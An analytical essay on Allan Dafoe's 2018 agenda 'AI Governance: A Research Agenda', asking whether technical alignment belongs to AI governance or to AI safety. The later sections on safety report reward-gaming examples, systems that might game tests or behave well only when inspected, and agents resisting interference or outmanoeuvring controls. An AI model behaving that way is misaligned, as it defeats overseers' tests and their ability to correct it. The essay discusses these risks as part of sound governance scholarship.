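# The 2018 AI Governance Research Agenda and the Place of Technical Alignment in Its Definition

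## The agenda, its author and its readers

*AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) is a 53-page survey of open questions about how humanity should handle powerful artificial intelligence. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, wrote most of it at the Future of Humanity Institute, a University of Oxford research centre that studied humanity's long-term prospects and the disasters that could cut them short. In the abstract he complained that scholars were still paying negligible attention to the AI revolution, and he intended the agenda to show newcomers what there was to work on. He defined AI governance, then a young field, as the study of "how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems".

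Apart from its one-line definition of AI governance, Dafoe's agenda suggests that alignment is not part of governance. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals and values that its makers, or humanity at large, intend. It is a central problem in AI safety, a technical field that already existed in 2018. Dafoe names AI safety as a separate field with the same goal as governance, and a footnote allows readers to treat the two as separate categories. The definition, taken alone, suggests that governance includes alignment, because a good transition to advanced AI depends partly on AI systems behaving well.

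### The institute, the programme and the author

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, initially for three years. In its closing statement, the institute describes a mix of philosophers, computer scientists, mathematicians and economists working on "big-picture questions for human civilization". AI became one of the biggest of those questions. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) dealt with the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people, and some of his colleagues worked on the technical side. Stuart Armstrong, for instance, co-wrote a 2016 paper on how to build AI agents that an operator can safely interrupt.

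Dafoe came to AI governance from the study of war. As a professor at Yale, he worked on peace between great powers, including the role of reputation and honour as motives for war, according to the Oxford Martin School's profile page *Allan Dafoe*. He started a research group on the global politics of AI at Yale in 2016 and the Governance of AI Program at Oxford in 2017. The Oxford programme became the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018. The agenda dates from the middle of this change of name, with "Centre" on its title page and "Program" still in its first footnote.

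Dafoe put the group at "almost a dozen" people in a podcast interview that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published in May 2018 (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*). Dafoe's *GovAI Annual Report 2018* lists five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates, probably the same group without the visitors. The work was mostly political. When Dafoe spoke to the Journal of International Affairs, the journal introduced the programme as one that "focuses on the political challenges" of rapid AI development.

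GovAI left Oxford in 2021 and relaunched as an independent non-profit on 29 October, according to GovAI (2023). The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024, after Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and then declined to renew the remaining contracts. Tom Ough's independent account, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, gives the same closing date. Dafoe took a senior role at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and handed over the day-to-day running of GovAI. The *GovAI Annual Report 2021* records his move from director to president. GovAI's *Allan Dafoe* gives his present post as Director of Frontier Safety and Governance at Google DeepMind.

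### From first draft to version 1.0

Dafoe finished a first draft in July 2017 and issued version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. In between, he presented the material in public, and the labels changed as he did.

The final agenda uses "AI governance" as the name for three groups of questions, which Dafoe calls research clusters. The first, the technical landscape, covers what AI can do, what it may soon do, and how hard it is to make safe. The second, AI politics, covers the conflicts and bargains among firms, governments and publics. The third, "AI ideal governance", covers the institutions people would build if they managed to cooperate.

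Dafoe uses the same three groups in the podcast interview, but calls the third simply "AI governance". CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, uses the same arrangement in *Governing the AI Revolution*, its announcement of a talk by Dafoe. In both, the technical questions, including the difficulty of safety, belong alongside AI governance rather than within it. By August, "AI governance" had become the name for all three groups.

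Dafoe was never strict about the words, which limits how much can be read into this. In the same interview he offers "AI governance" and "AI politics" as alternative names for the entire subject, which people around the institute had until then mostly called "AI strategy". The Stanford announcement also refers to the whole task as the AI governance problem, and adds that work on it must draw on "the full body of social science and policy expertise". Still, the history is a reason for caution about the August definition, because some of its breadth may come from a change to a label that had named the whole subject for only a few months.

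The final document has nine numbered chapters, 118 footnotes and an appendix on what makes a good forecasting question. In the first footnote, Dafoe takes responsibility for most of the text and credits other people, mainly from his own programme, with substantial input to several portions. He then thanks about forty people for comments, conversations and related work. The list includes people from both fields. On the technical side are Dario Amodei, lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Jan Leike, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who all worked on alignment. Duncan Snidal, Robert Trager and Ken Schultz are scholars of international relations. The list shows that the two groups were talking to each other and that safety researchers had a chance to object to how Dafoe described their work. It doesn't show where one field ends and the other begins, since people often thank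 colleagues in neighbouring fields.

### "Safety" and "alignment" in 2018

In 2018 the main heading for technical work on dangerous AI was "AI safety", though a present-day reader may expect "alignment". *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an essay by a founding research director of the British government's AI Security Institute, traces the change in usage. The essayist argues that people worried about AI destroying humanity adopted "AI safety" around 2015, partly to make their concern respectable by placing it alongside ordinary engineering worries such as self-driving cars that crash. Around the same time, others in that community began to use "AI alignment" for the narrower problem of keeping a superintelligent system from pursuing goals at odds with those of its creators or of humanity. By 2021, when the essayist wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject, "alignment" had become the more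 popular term for the technical work.

This is one participant's memory, and the motive behind the choice of "safety" is the essayist's own interpretation, but Dafoe's usage fits this account well. His chapter is titled "AI Safety", and the field it describes ranges from aligning superintelligent systems to making car software that can withstand a mass terrorist hack. Because alignment is one part of safety, the agenda's treatment of it is found mostly in what Dafoe wrote about safety.

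A toy case he mentions, from the AI company OpenAI, shows the basic worry. Researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing video game. They wanted it to race, but they rewarded it for the game's score, and a boat could collect points by hitting targets along the course. The program learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets over and over, and never finished the race. Nothing had broken, and nobody had hacked or misused the program. It scored very well, but the researchers had chosen the wrong measure to reward.

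This failure is funny in a video game, but it could also occur in a system that runs something important, and a more capable system will be better at finding such loopholes. Dafoe quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compares the situation to the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food did too. Alignment researchers look for ways to give a system the right goal, or to make it behave acceptably when the goal is slightly off. This work is a job for people who build and study AI systems, and it is hard even if every company and government involved has good intentions.

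### Advanced and transformative AI

"Advanced AI" is the looser of two other important terms in the definition. In a footnote, Dafoe writes that it "gestures towards" systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those of 2018. He avoids tying it to artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities. Read literally, the term covers many systems released since then.

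"Transformative AI" is advanced AI "that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth, or power". Dafoe explains in another footnote that other writers had used the word for very different sizes of impact. Holden Karnofsky of the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy meant a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, while others meant the routine reorganisation of an industry. Dafoe chose a level in between and called the largest impacts "revolutionary impacts".

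He acknowledged that a wider concept may draw researchers' attention away from the most important cases, though it also lets them join the broader conversation about AI's effects, most of which has nothing to do with revolutions. He chose it mainly because huge changes often look small at the start. To most people, he remarked, the first domesticated plants and the first steam engines "would not have looked revolutionary".

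In the introduction, Dafoe writes that AI experts see roughly a 10% chance within one decade, and 25% within two, of AI that could radically transform welfare, wealth or power. The figures come from a survey of AI researchers that he co-wrote, and his footnote explains that they refer to something much more demanding, AI that is better than all humans at all tasks. Less capable AI could also be transformative, so by the respondents' estimates the chance of transformative AI should be at least as high as these figures. Dafoe adds that nobody should regard the forecasts as especially reliable, because the respondents had no proven record of estimating probabilities well.

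Transformative AI is a separate idea from misaligned AI. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe asks what would happen if AI research stopped improving and people only collected more data, built more sensors and added more computers. He thinks some extreme risks would remain. Governments could identify citizens by their faces or the way they walk. He also points out that many authoritarian governments and coups have failed because soldiers refused to fire on the public, and that armed robots with their own chain of command would remove this protection. Such robots would do exactly what their owner wanted, so solving alignment, in the narrow sense of making a system follow its maker's goals, would not reduce the danger and could make the robots more useful to a dictator. A large part of the agenda concerns dangers of this sort.

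### For whom Dafoe wrote

The preface consists mostly of six numbered warnings. The first, about scope, explains that Dafoe concentrates on extreme risks from advanced AI. He does not claim that extreme outcomes are likely, or even that they are the most important ones. He gives several reasons for putting risks ahead of opportunities. Risks are often more urgent to foresee, markets are less likely to deal with them, and many people mind a loss more than they enjoy a gain. He focuses on extreme risks rather than moderate ones because he was writing for "scholars, policymakers, and philanthropists who prioritize addressing extreme stakes", many of them in the effective altruism community, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

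Some of that audience also funded the programme. In the 2018 annual report, Dafoe thanks funders including Open Philanthropy, which had just awarded the institute £13.3 million, and the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of powerful technology. Both were interested in AI safety before there was much of a governance field to fund. Readers from these circles would already have known AI safety as a field with its own people and research programmes, so Dafoe had little need to say that he was leaving the technical work to researchers in that field. This is an inference from the audience, and it would explain why he could define governance so loosely without expecting to be misread.

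The other warnings are about the limits of the document. Dafoe admits that it may feel like a "firehose" of questions and advises people to skim most of it. Even so, he calls it an introduction, far from a full account, and expects that getting up to speed in the field could take several months. The annual report, by contrast, presents the agenda as the most comprehensive attempt to date, which was quite possibly true, since there were few others. He declines to rank the questions for the field as a whole, preferring that people specialise according to their skills and interests. In the sixth warning, headed "Not authoritative", he writes that the agenda covers topics beyond his expertise and invites specialists to write short reviews of whatever he has neglected.

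His reading advice suggests what he took the subject to be. For a rich overview of the field he recommends Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and picks out four chapters, which cover how quickly an intelligence explosion might unfold, whether one project could gain a decisive lead, worlds with many competing powers, and the overall strategic picture. He does not include the chapter on the control problem, the closest thing in the book to a general introduction to what people now call alignment, but he cites it later, in the agenda's chapter on AI safety.

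Political scientists were among the first to hear him present the finished version. Oxford Talks' *AI Governance* (2018) lists a session on 18 October, seven weeks after publication, in the international relations research colloquium at the university's politics department.

This affects how much weight readers should give to single phrases in the agenda. Dafoe expected to revise it, and parts of it still read like working notes; one footnote near the end contains only the word "Paretotopia" and a question mark. He is a political scientist and warns readers that some topics lie outside his expertise, so he probably did not mean to claim a branch of computer science for AI governance in one sentence of his introduction. Still, he chose his definition and placed it where new readers would see it first.

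## What the agenda's definitions say about AI safety

Five passages in the agenda bear on whether AI safety belongs to governance: the definition of AI governance near the end of the introduction's first paragraph, the statement of the AI governance problem in the abstract, a paragraph comparing governance with safety, an imaginary story about an AI lab, and a footnote on page 25. The passages don't quite agree, so the answer depends largely on which ones a reader treats as definitive and which as loosely worded.

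### The abstract and the one-line definition

In the abstract, Dafoe calls for research on the AI governance problem, which he defines as the task of designing worldwide norms, policies and institutions that give advanced AI the best chance of "beneficial development and use". The aim is broad, but the means are limited to things that a parliament, a treaty conference, a profession or a company board can set up. A new technique for training AI systems might contribute a great deal to "beneficial development", but it isn't a norm, a policy or an institution.

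Dafoe (2019) used the word "governance" in much the same way a year later. In his slides *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, he described it as the processes by which people make and implement decisions, and gave norms, policies, institutions and laws as examples.

The one-line definition in the introduction describes a field of study rather than a problem. Its first part could cover almost anything that affects how well humanity navigates the transition to advanced AI, but the rest narrows the focus to "the political, economic, military, governance, and ethical dimensions". Dafoe does not list a technical dimension.

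Dafoe's list of dimensions shows what he thought was central to the field, but it doesn't set the field's limits. It is also circular, because it makes governance one of the five dimensions of governance. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field's vocabulary, distinguishes several kinds of definition that lawmakers use. Some set the limits of a word's ordinary meaning, some extend it to things that people wouldn't normally include, and some narrow it by expressly ruling things out. Dafoe's list does none of these. The phrase "focusing on" doesn't draw a boundary, since a field that focuses on politics and economics may still contain some engineering.

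Dafoe doesn't seem to have been attached to the wording either. In the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, he introduced the same sentence as "one formulation" and dropped the five dimensions.

### The comparison with AI safety

In the agenda's next paragraph, Dafoe writes that people often pair AI governance with AI safety, and that both "have the goal of helping humanity develop beneficial AI". He says safety focuses on "the technical questions of how AI is built", while governance focuses on "the institutions and contexts in which AI is built and used".

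Under the agenda's definition, governance researchers try to improve the odds that the people who build and use advanced AI have the goals, incentives, worldview, time, training, resources, support and organisational home they need to do so for the benefit of humanity.

Suppose an engineer discovers, shortly before a launch, that a new system gives dangerous advice when users phrase their requests in an unusual way. Finding out why this happens and how to stop it is safety work. But she also needs a manager who will listen to her, a launch date that can move, and an employer that won't lose the market by delaying, all of which are matters of governance. Protecting users depends both on finding a fix and on the company not launching without it.

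Under this division, alignment is plainly safety work, because making a system pursue the right goal is a technical question about how to build it. A reader can use the definition to count alignment as governance only by ignoring the paragraph that follows it.

### A lab close to a breakthrough

Dafoe then describes a hypothetical situation he calls "urgent, though not implausible". A year from now, a leading AI lab comes to think that profound progress may be close. It concludes that with a big push it could probably reach, within 6 to 24 months, new superhuman capabilities in areas that matter for power. His examples include lie detection, cyber-operations, intelligence analysis, persuasion, engineering and possibly AI research.

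In Dafoe's scenario, people know that something big is coming but very little about the details. They can't tell which capabilities will arrive first, or whether several small advances might add up to a transformative one. They don't know which deployment plans and governance regimes would be best for the world. Dafoe includes "How can one build advanced AI in a safe way" among these open questions, along with how difficult doing so will be.

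He then describes the AI governance problem as "preparing for this scenario", along with everything else about advanced AI that carries high stakes. This second definition is much wider than the one in the abstract because it does not limit how to prepare. If nobody knows how to build advanced AI safely, working that out in advance is an obvious way to prepare, and possibly the best one. Someone who read only this page could reasonably conclude that alignment research is work on the governance problem.

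The passage can also be read more modestly, though. It lists the safety question among the things that people in the story don't know, and preparing for that ignorance is different from answering the question. A health ministry can prepare for an epidemic that has no vaccine by stockpiling masks, planning hospital space and paying a university to look for a vaccine. The ministry has to deal with the lack of a vaccine, but virologists do the research.

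Most of Dafoe's follow-up questions are about policy. He asks what advice to give AI labs, governments, NGOs and publics, and what international arrangements would keep firms and countries from racing dangerously for short-sighted advantage. He lists "technologies" among the possible parts of those arrangements, alongside plans, protocols and organisations, so even here he expected governance to need some technical products of its own.

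### Footnote 56

The most explicit passage on how AI safety relates to governance is footnote 56, which Dafoe attached to the heading of his chapter on AI safety, twenty pages after the definition. He uses "AI Safety" for the "distinct, specialized field focusing on technical aspects of building beneficial and safe AI". He adds that the names of the two fields, safety and governance, "can be used as exclusive (and exhaustive) categories" for sorting the work that beneficial AI requires. He says the agenda summarises "the aspects of AI Safety especially relevant to AI Governance".

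If safety and governance are treated as exclusive and exhaustive categories, every useful project belongs to exactly one of them. Technical work on building AI counts as safety, and everything else counts as governance, so nobody needs the one-line definition to identify governance work.

But Dafoe wrote "can be used", which is weaker than "are". He allows the two terms to be used as exclusive and exhaustive categories without claiming that the fields themselves divide that way. Similarly, a librarian can sensibly sort books into fiction and non-fiction even though some books, such as an invented memoir, don't clearly belong to either. Dafoe's phrase also suggests that he knew of other usages, in which the two terms overlap, and saw no need to forbid them.

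Dafoe's footnote allows people to treat safety and governance as mutually exclusive. That would contradict his definition of governance if the definition included alignment. So when he wrote the footnote, he can't have thought that his definition made alignment part of governance. This doesn't show that he always kept the two fields apart, or that he thought everyone should.

The word "relevant" in his last sentence is a smaller clue, since people usually call something relevant to a field when it lies outside the field. Chemistry is relevant to medicine, but it would be strange to say that of surgery, which is part of medicine.

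### The wide reading and the separate-fields reading

The passages can be read as making technical alignment part of AI governance, or as treating AI safety and AI governance as separate fields that share one goal.

The argument for the wide reading starts from the definition of AI governance as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI. Humanity can't navigate it well if the most powerful systems pursue the wrong goals. Dafoe clearly accepts this, because he lists superhuman systems "not fully aligned with human values" among four sources of catastrophic risk, along with robust totalitarianism, great-power war and the gradual erosion of values by competition. Research on how to align AI systems is therefore research on how to navigate the transition, which makes it part of AI governance.

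The last step is the weak one, because a field that studies how to reach a goal doesn't automatically include all the work that helps to reach it. Public health researchers study how populations can stay healthy, and antibiotics help greatly, but a chemist who synthesises a new antibiotic is not usually a public health researcher. The step would also imply that chip designers and power engineers work in AI governance, since secure computer chips and a reliable electricity supply would help humanity navigate the transition.

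A defender of the wide reading could fairly reply that alignment is much more central to the subject than electricity is. That is probably why the wide reading seems natural and "power engineering is AI governance" doesn't. But Dafoe's definition includes no test of centrality, so the reply needs another principle for deciding what counts. The natural place to look for one is his next paragraph, where he assigns the technical questions to AI safety.

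The comparison paragraph and the footnote support the separate-fields reading, and the abstract's short list of means fits it too. The remark that people pair the two terms is very weak evidence, since British universities award degrees in "medicine and surgery" although surgery is a branch of medicine. Dafoe's division of the subject matter is better evidence, but he describes what each field "focuses on", which leaves room for some overlap. Anyone who accepts this reading also has to explain why he put a safety question into the scenario that defines the governance problem, and why a governance agenda has a chapter on AI safety at all.

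### Whether the two readings can be reconciled

One way to reconcile the passages is to read the one-line definition as describing a goal that safety and governance researchers share, which is getting humanity through the transition safely. The definition would then leave open who does which work. The comparison paragraph fits this reading, because Dafoe names the common goal there and then divides the work. But he defines governance by what it "studies", and a field's subject matter isn't the same as its purpose, so the reading requires assuming that he worded the definition loosely.

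The introduction, at least, is better read as describing a wide problem and a narrower field. The governance problem covers everything that could go badly wrong with advanced AI, including misaligned systems. The field of AI governance concentrates on the political, economic, military and ethical side and relies on AI safety for the engineering. On this reading, the lab scenario describes the problem, while the list of dimensions and the comparison with safety describe the field. The abstract fits slightly less well, because there Dafoe defines the problem itself by norms, policies and institutions.

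This account helps explain a claim he makes shortly after the scenario. He writes that building the right institutions is "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing adequately with the four catastrophic risks, and that without them perhaps only "a technical miracle" would be enough. Misaligned AI is one of the four, and no treaty can make a computer program pursue the right goal, which raises the question of how institutions could be close to sufficient.

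Institutions could be sufficient in two ways. They could ensure that alignment research happens by funding it and protecting developers from pressure to launch too soon. They could also stop everyone from building dangerous systems, either permanently or until the research is finished. In both cases governance covers the danger of misalignment, but the people who set up the institutions don't do the alignment research. This claim about institutions is bold and open to doubt. If alignment proved impossible, or too expensive for any political arrangement to fund, institutions could only stop people from building dangerous systems. Still, the claim suggests that Dafoe saw a broad problem with a separate technical field inside it.

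A later definition, in *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, avoids most of this trouble by stating the field's object and purpose separately. It defines the field as "the study and shaping of local and global governance systems" that affect AI, and gives its purpose as helping the world navigate the transition. This wording gives very little support to the wide reading, since a method for aligning a model isn't a governance system.

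### Three projects

Concrete research projects make the differences easier to see. Dafoe never classified these projects, but each has some basis in the agenda.

The first researcher develops a method for training a model from human preferences. People choose the better of two outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the researcher trains the main model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Dafoe mentions learning human preferences among the approaches to alignment and cites a 2017 paper on it by Dario Amodei, Jan Leike and others.

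Another researcher studies how long systems need to be tested before they can be deployed safely. She tests several systems for months, counts the new faults found each week, and estimates when few new ones will appear. Dafoe names "evaluation time" as one of the inputs that probably affect how safe a system is, and says governance researchers need to understand how such inputs translate into safety.

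The last project is a tool that lets outsiders verify a property of a system. For example, two countries might agree not to deploy AI capable of a certain kind of cyberattack. Each would want to check the other's systems without revealing how its own systems work. A good tool would let an inspector confirm that a system lacks this capability and learn almost nothing else about it.

| Passage | Training from human preferences | Study of testing time | Tool for outside verification |
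|---|---|---|---|
| Governance problem in the abstract | Outside governance | Outside, but useful for writing a policy | Unclear, since an institution would use it but it isn't one |
| Definition, up to the comma | Governance | Governance | Governance |
| Definition with the five dimensions | At the edge, perhaps ethical | Partly economic | Partly political and military |
| Comparison with AI safety | Safety | Safety by method, governance by purpose | Fits neither side well |
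| Lab scenario | Governance | Governance | Governance |
| Footnote 56 | Safety | Probably safety | One or the other, with no clear answer |

Every project gets the same result in the two rows that support the wide reading, the scenario and the first half of the definition. Nearly any project that helped would get that result too, so these rows can't distinguish one kind of work from another. In every row where the projects' results differ, preference training falls outside governance or at its edge.

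The two readings differ most sharply on preference training, because it is purely alignment research. The wide reading has one more argument in its favor. After the lab scenario, Dafoe asks what people would need to know and arrange "to elicit and integrate people's values", and a method that learns from preferences does elicit values of a sort. But he seems to have had in mind how a society brings together the values of many groups. Technically, the training method works just as well whether the people choosing between outputs are a cross-section of humanity or twelve contractors in one office. Deciding whose preferences to collect is a governance question that researchers can study without training a model.

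The testing study seems mixed, since its methods are technical and its results matter mostly for policy. "Time" is one of the eight things that Dafoe wants governance to secure for developers. If most serious faults appear within a month, a rule requiring two months of testing would burden companies little, and they might accept it readily. If faults keep appearing after a year, a company that waits could lose its lead to a rival that doesn't, and the rule would need much stronger enforcement. Still, the technical and policy parts separate fairly easily, because one person can measure how quickly faults appear and another can design a rule around the result. Under the footnote's two categories, the measurement is safety and the rule is governance.

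The verification tool doesn't fit neatly into any category. Building it takes computer science, so it can't be simply a norm or an institution. But inspecting a dangerous system doesn't directly make it safer. The tool helps by letting people trust an agreement. Dafoe's remarks support classifying it as either safety or governance. He describes AI safety as the technical field that builds techniques to reduce the risks from advanced AI, and the tool surely counts as one. But he also lists technical verification of some properties of systems as a possible governance arrangement, alongside whistleblower protections.

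This project is also much harder to split than the testing study, because the countries' promises depend on what a tool could check, and the engineers can't decide what to check without knowing what the countries might promise. For the sake of a political bargain, Dafoe asks whether an AI system could be designed with its objectives separate from its capabilities, so that non-experts could judge the objectives and inspectors would learn fewer technical secrets.

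Dafoe thought that compliance would be harder and slower to verify in AI than in other areas of international cooperation. He hoped for "creative technical possibilities" that would improve verification, and he recognized that much might depend on such work. He recommended "technical and governance research" to find workable agreements. Researchers later called this kind of work technical AI governance.

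The verification tool is therefore a problem for anyone who treats the footnote's categories as exclusive. But it gives little support to the wide reading, because it shows only that some technical work belongs at least partly to governance. It does not suggest that a method for making a model pursue the right goal belongs there too.

### What the wording can show about intent

Dafoe distinguishes AI governance from AI safety in the paragraph after the definition and again in the footnote, and he calls AI safety "the technical field" in the next chapter. This repetition shows that he had the distinction in mind, which makes it even less likely that he meant to include alignment in governance.

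His reasons for the looser phrases are harder to determine. He may have written "can be used" out of ordinary academic caution, out of politeness towards colleagues who used the terms differently, or because he hadn't made up his mind. It is equally unclear why he left out the technical dimension. He may have wanted to exclude engineering from the field, or he may have felt that the technical landscape, one of his three research clusters, already covered it.

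The agenda's two definitions of the AI governance problem are probably the best guide to Dafoe's thinking. One is on the first page and the other is a few pages later. They differ enormously in scope, but he doesn't remark on this. If he had cared a great deal about exactly where governance ended, he would have noticed the difference. More likely, he had a good idea of which work he wanted more people to do and didn't worry much about the border with AI safety.

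## AI safety within the technical landscape cluster

Dafoe explains his three research clusters by comparing AI governance to building a new city. The technical landscape is like the builders' knowledge of their materials, such as the strength and likely future price of steel. AI politics is like dealing with developers, residents and businesses who want different things and can easily leave one another worse off. AI ideal governance is like working out which infrastructure, laws and norms would make the best city, and drawing a master plan that these groups could accept.

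City builders study steel because it limits what they can plan, but they don't make it. If AI safety is like the steel, governance researchers need to know a good deal about it but can leave the safety research to others. The document can also be read more literally. In the abstract, Dafoe divides "the field" into the three clusters, and AI safety is one of the three chapters in the first. On this reading, safety research, including alignment, would be part of AI governance just because it has a chapter there.

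Dafoe's explanation of the clusters is weak evidence against the literal reading. He describes each cluster as a set of problems and approaches where "the density of conversation is likely to be greater", so he was grouping topics by who would need to talk to whom. A better test of that reading is what he put in the chapter and what he wanted governance researchers to do with it.

### Mapping and forecasting progress

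The technical landscape takes up pages 15 to 33 of the agenda, and AI safety fills about nine of those nineteen pages. The rest covers what AI might become able to do and how to forecast this. Dafoe thinks this work needs people who know AI, but he also asks for economic modelling, statistics, the history of technology, scenario planning and skill at eliciting expert opinion, which are mostly skills for studying AI from the outside.

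Dafoe first asks whether progress will be rapid and broad. If most of the important capabilities arrive in one sudden burst, there is little point in studying their order. He lists several ways this could happen. For example, many tasks might depend on one common ability, so that a single discovery makes them all possible. AI might also become good at AI research, with each generation of systems speeding up work on the next.

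Another possibility is that progress depends on several inputs at once. In a footnote, Dafoe models this as f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z), where the scarcest input sets the level of progress. If Y and Z are at 1 and X is at 0, progress is 0, and it jumps to 1 when X does. People in the field call the unused reserve an "overhang", such as a large stock of computers that a better algorithm could suddenly put to use. Sceptics reply that technological progress has usually been gradual, piecemeal and uneven. Dafoe cites people on both sides without endorsing either.

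He also wants researchers to work out the strategic character of new capabilities. A technology is "defense-biased", for instance, if attacking takes relatively more resources than defending, and he thinks such technologies make a world of several great powers more stable. An AI system that finds and repairs security holes might have this effect, while one that exploits them might do the opposite. Researchers asking such questions need to understand what the system does, but don't need to be able to build it.

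In the chapter on measurement, Dafoe names computing power, talent, data, insight and money as the plausible key inputs to AI progress, and reports two trends in computing. The amount of computation a dollar buys had recently been doubling every three to five years. Over the previous five years, the computation developers used for the leading training runs had been doubling every three and a half months, roughly an elevenfold increase each year. Cheaper hardware can explain only a small part of that growth, so most of it must have come from developers using far more hardware or using it for longer.

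He hopes researchers can use data like these to build an "AI production function", a model of how progress depends on the inputs. He wants explicit theories that make many testable predictions, instead of guesses by experts whose accuracy goes unmeasured and who perhaps revise their views informally. If the models fail, he writes, researchers will at least have "hard evidence of our ignorance". He later applies the same approach to safety.

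### "Too dumb" and "too clever"

Dafoe begins the chapter on AI safety by noting how much work people put into making sure that bridges stay up, brakes work, hospitals give patients the right drugs and nuclear bombs don't go off by mistake. He expects that making powerful AI systems safe will also take substantial effort.

Simple systems cause accidents because they are "too dumb". Image classifiers can fail when someone alters the input very slightly. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users and soon made offensive remarks, which the company had not anticipated. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs produced 20,000 erroneous trades and a sudden trillion-dollar fall in the value of US financial markets. Automated safety mechanisms stopped the crash because it happened too quickly for people to step in.

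More advanced systems can instead be "too clever", finding solutions their designers didn't intend. One example is the boat that drove in circles for points. In another, researchers used a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly varies candidates and selects the best, to evolve an oscillating electronic circuit. The resulting circuit worked as a radio receiver and picked up signals from nearby computers. A tic-tac-toe program learned to beat its rivals with a "memory bomb".

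More capable systems have fewer "too dumb" accidents but are more likely to have "too clever" ones. A company could therefore wrongly conclude that its products are getting safer because they make fewer silly mistakes every year. Dafoe expects later systems to understand human motives, become better at persuasion and deception, and perhaps outmanoeuvre the controls people build around them.

He compares this problem to controlling companies. Governments try to write laws that make the pursuit of profit benefit society, and they often fail. His examples are Enron's creative accounting, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Theranos's deception of its investors, and Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. He points out that these scandals happened even though the companies were full of informed people with common sense and the regulators were roughly as intelligent as the firms. A powerful AI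 system might lack common sense and be much more intelligent than whoever oversees it.

The comparison comes naturally to a political scientist, but technical researchers made it too. Everitt, Lea and Hutter's *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), a survey that Dafoe draws on, gives polluting companies as a milder example of what happens when something optimises a goal that leaves out part of what people value. The comparison explains why alignment is hard in terms a policy audience will recognise, but it doesn't imply that alignment is a policy problem. It is also less helpful as a guide to solutions, because courts can fine a company and imprison its directors, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent would be for a program.

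### Five insights and two kinds of risk

Much of the early thinking about AI safety concerned machines at or above human level, which did not exist. Dafoe credits this work with five insights but gives each only a line or two, so the explanations in the technical survey are useful.

The orthogonality thesis holds that a system of any level of intelligence could pursue any goal. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a very intelligent machine whose goal is to make paperclips or to compute the digits of π. Such a machine would use its intelligence to pursue the goal rather than to judge it, although people tend to assume that it would eventually notice the goal is pointless. Good goals therefore won't emerge automatically as systems become more capable, and people have to design them in.

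Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate goals. The machine computing π can compute more digits if it has more computers, if it improves its own abilities and if nobody changes its goal. So it has a reason to acquire resources and resist interference, even though it isn't hostile to anyone. Everitt and colleagues mention exceptions. For example, an agent might change its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to make deals with it.

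The remaining insights are about what developers can't rely on. Testing may not be enough, because a system may be too complex for its overseers to understand, or may be able to model the test and game it. Human preferences are hard to specify formally, and a powerful system given a flawed specification as its goal can fail in extreme ways. Some of the most dangerous failures are ones nobody has thought of yet.

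When Dafoe wrote, these were mostly arguments about hypothetical machines. The point about testing has the clearest consequences for governance, because much safety regulation consists of testing products before sale. A car can't detect a crash test, but if an AI system could tell when inspectors were watching and behaved well only then, a certificate based on their inspection would be worth very little.

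All five insights are about what Dafoe calls accident risk, where a particular designed system does something undesirable. He contrasts this with systemic risk, which comes from many competing and cooperating agents and which AI can amplify. His example is inadvertent nuclear war. If AI made submarines much easier to find, governments that had relied on hidden submarines to deter an attack might become nervous and make their forces quicker to launch, before anyone had worked out new rules or understandings. This could happen even if every submarine-finding system worked as its makers intended. In his 2019 slides, where he describes work with Remco Zwetsloot, Dafoe called these "structural risks" and listed them alongside accidents and misuse. He traced them to conditions such as unclear responsibility, competitive incentives and rapidly changing technology.

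Engineers can't fix a problem like this by improving any one of the systems, and it is a matter of international politics. Yet Dafoe discusses it in the chapter on AI safety and includes "emergent risks" among the things the technical field should reduce. A topic's location in the agenda is therefore a poor guide to which field is responsible for it. The technical landscape cluster can likewise contain a chapter on the work of engineers.

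### The properties of a safe system

Dafoe cites a survey of AI researchers that he co-wrote as evidence that the field matters. Most respondents thought superhuman AI was very likely to be beneficial, but a majority also gave at least a 15% chance to an outcome that was "on balance bad" or worse, and at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one such as human extinction.

Dafoe wants solutions that still work as systems become more powerful, and he gives an example of a fix that wouldn't. When Google's photo software labelled pictures of black people as gorillas, the company removed "gorilla" and similar categories from the service. That stopped the offensive labels but didn't make the software better at recognising people, and nobody could make a powerful system safe by removing categories one at a time.

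He then sets out six groups of properties that people might want a system to have, adapted from Everitt and colleagues:

- **Reliability and security.** The system behaves as intended in a wide range of situations, including when somebody attacks it.
- **Corrigibility.** The system lets a human overseer correct it if its makers got something wrong.
- **Intelligibility.** People can understand what the system has learned and why it acts as it does.
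- **Value specification.** The system has the right goals, perhaps because it learned them from human preferences. This is the property closest to alignment.
- **Limited capabilities.** Developers restrict what the system can do, for instance by allowing it only to answer questions.
- **Guarantees.** Developers can prove, for example, an upper limit on the probability of unsafe behaviour.

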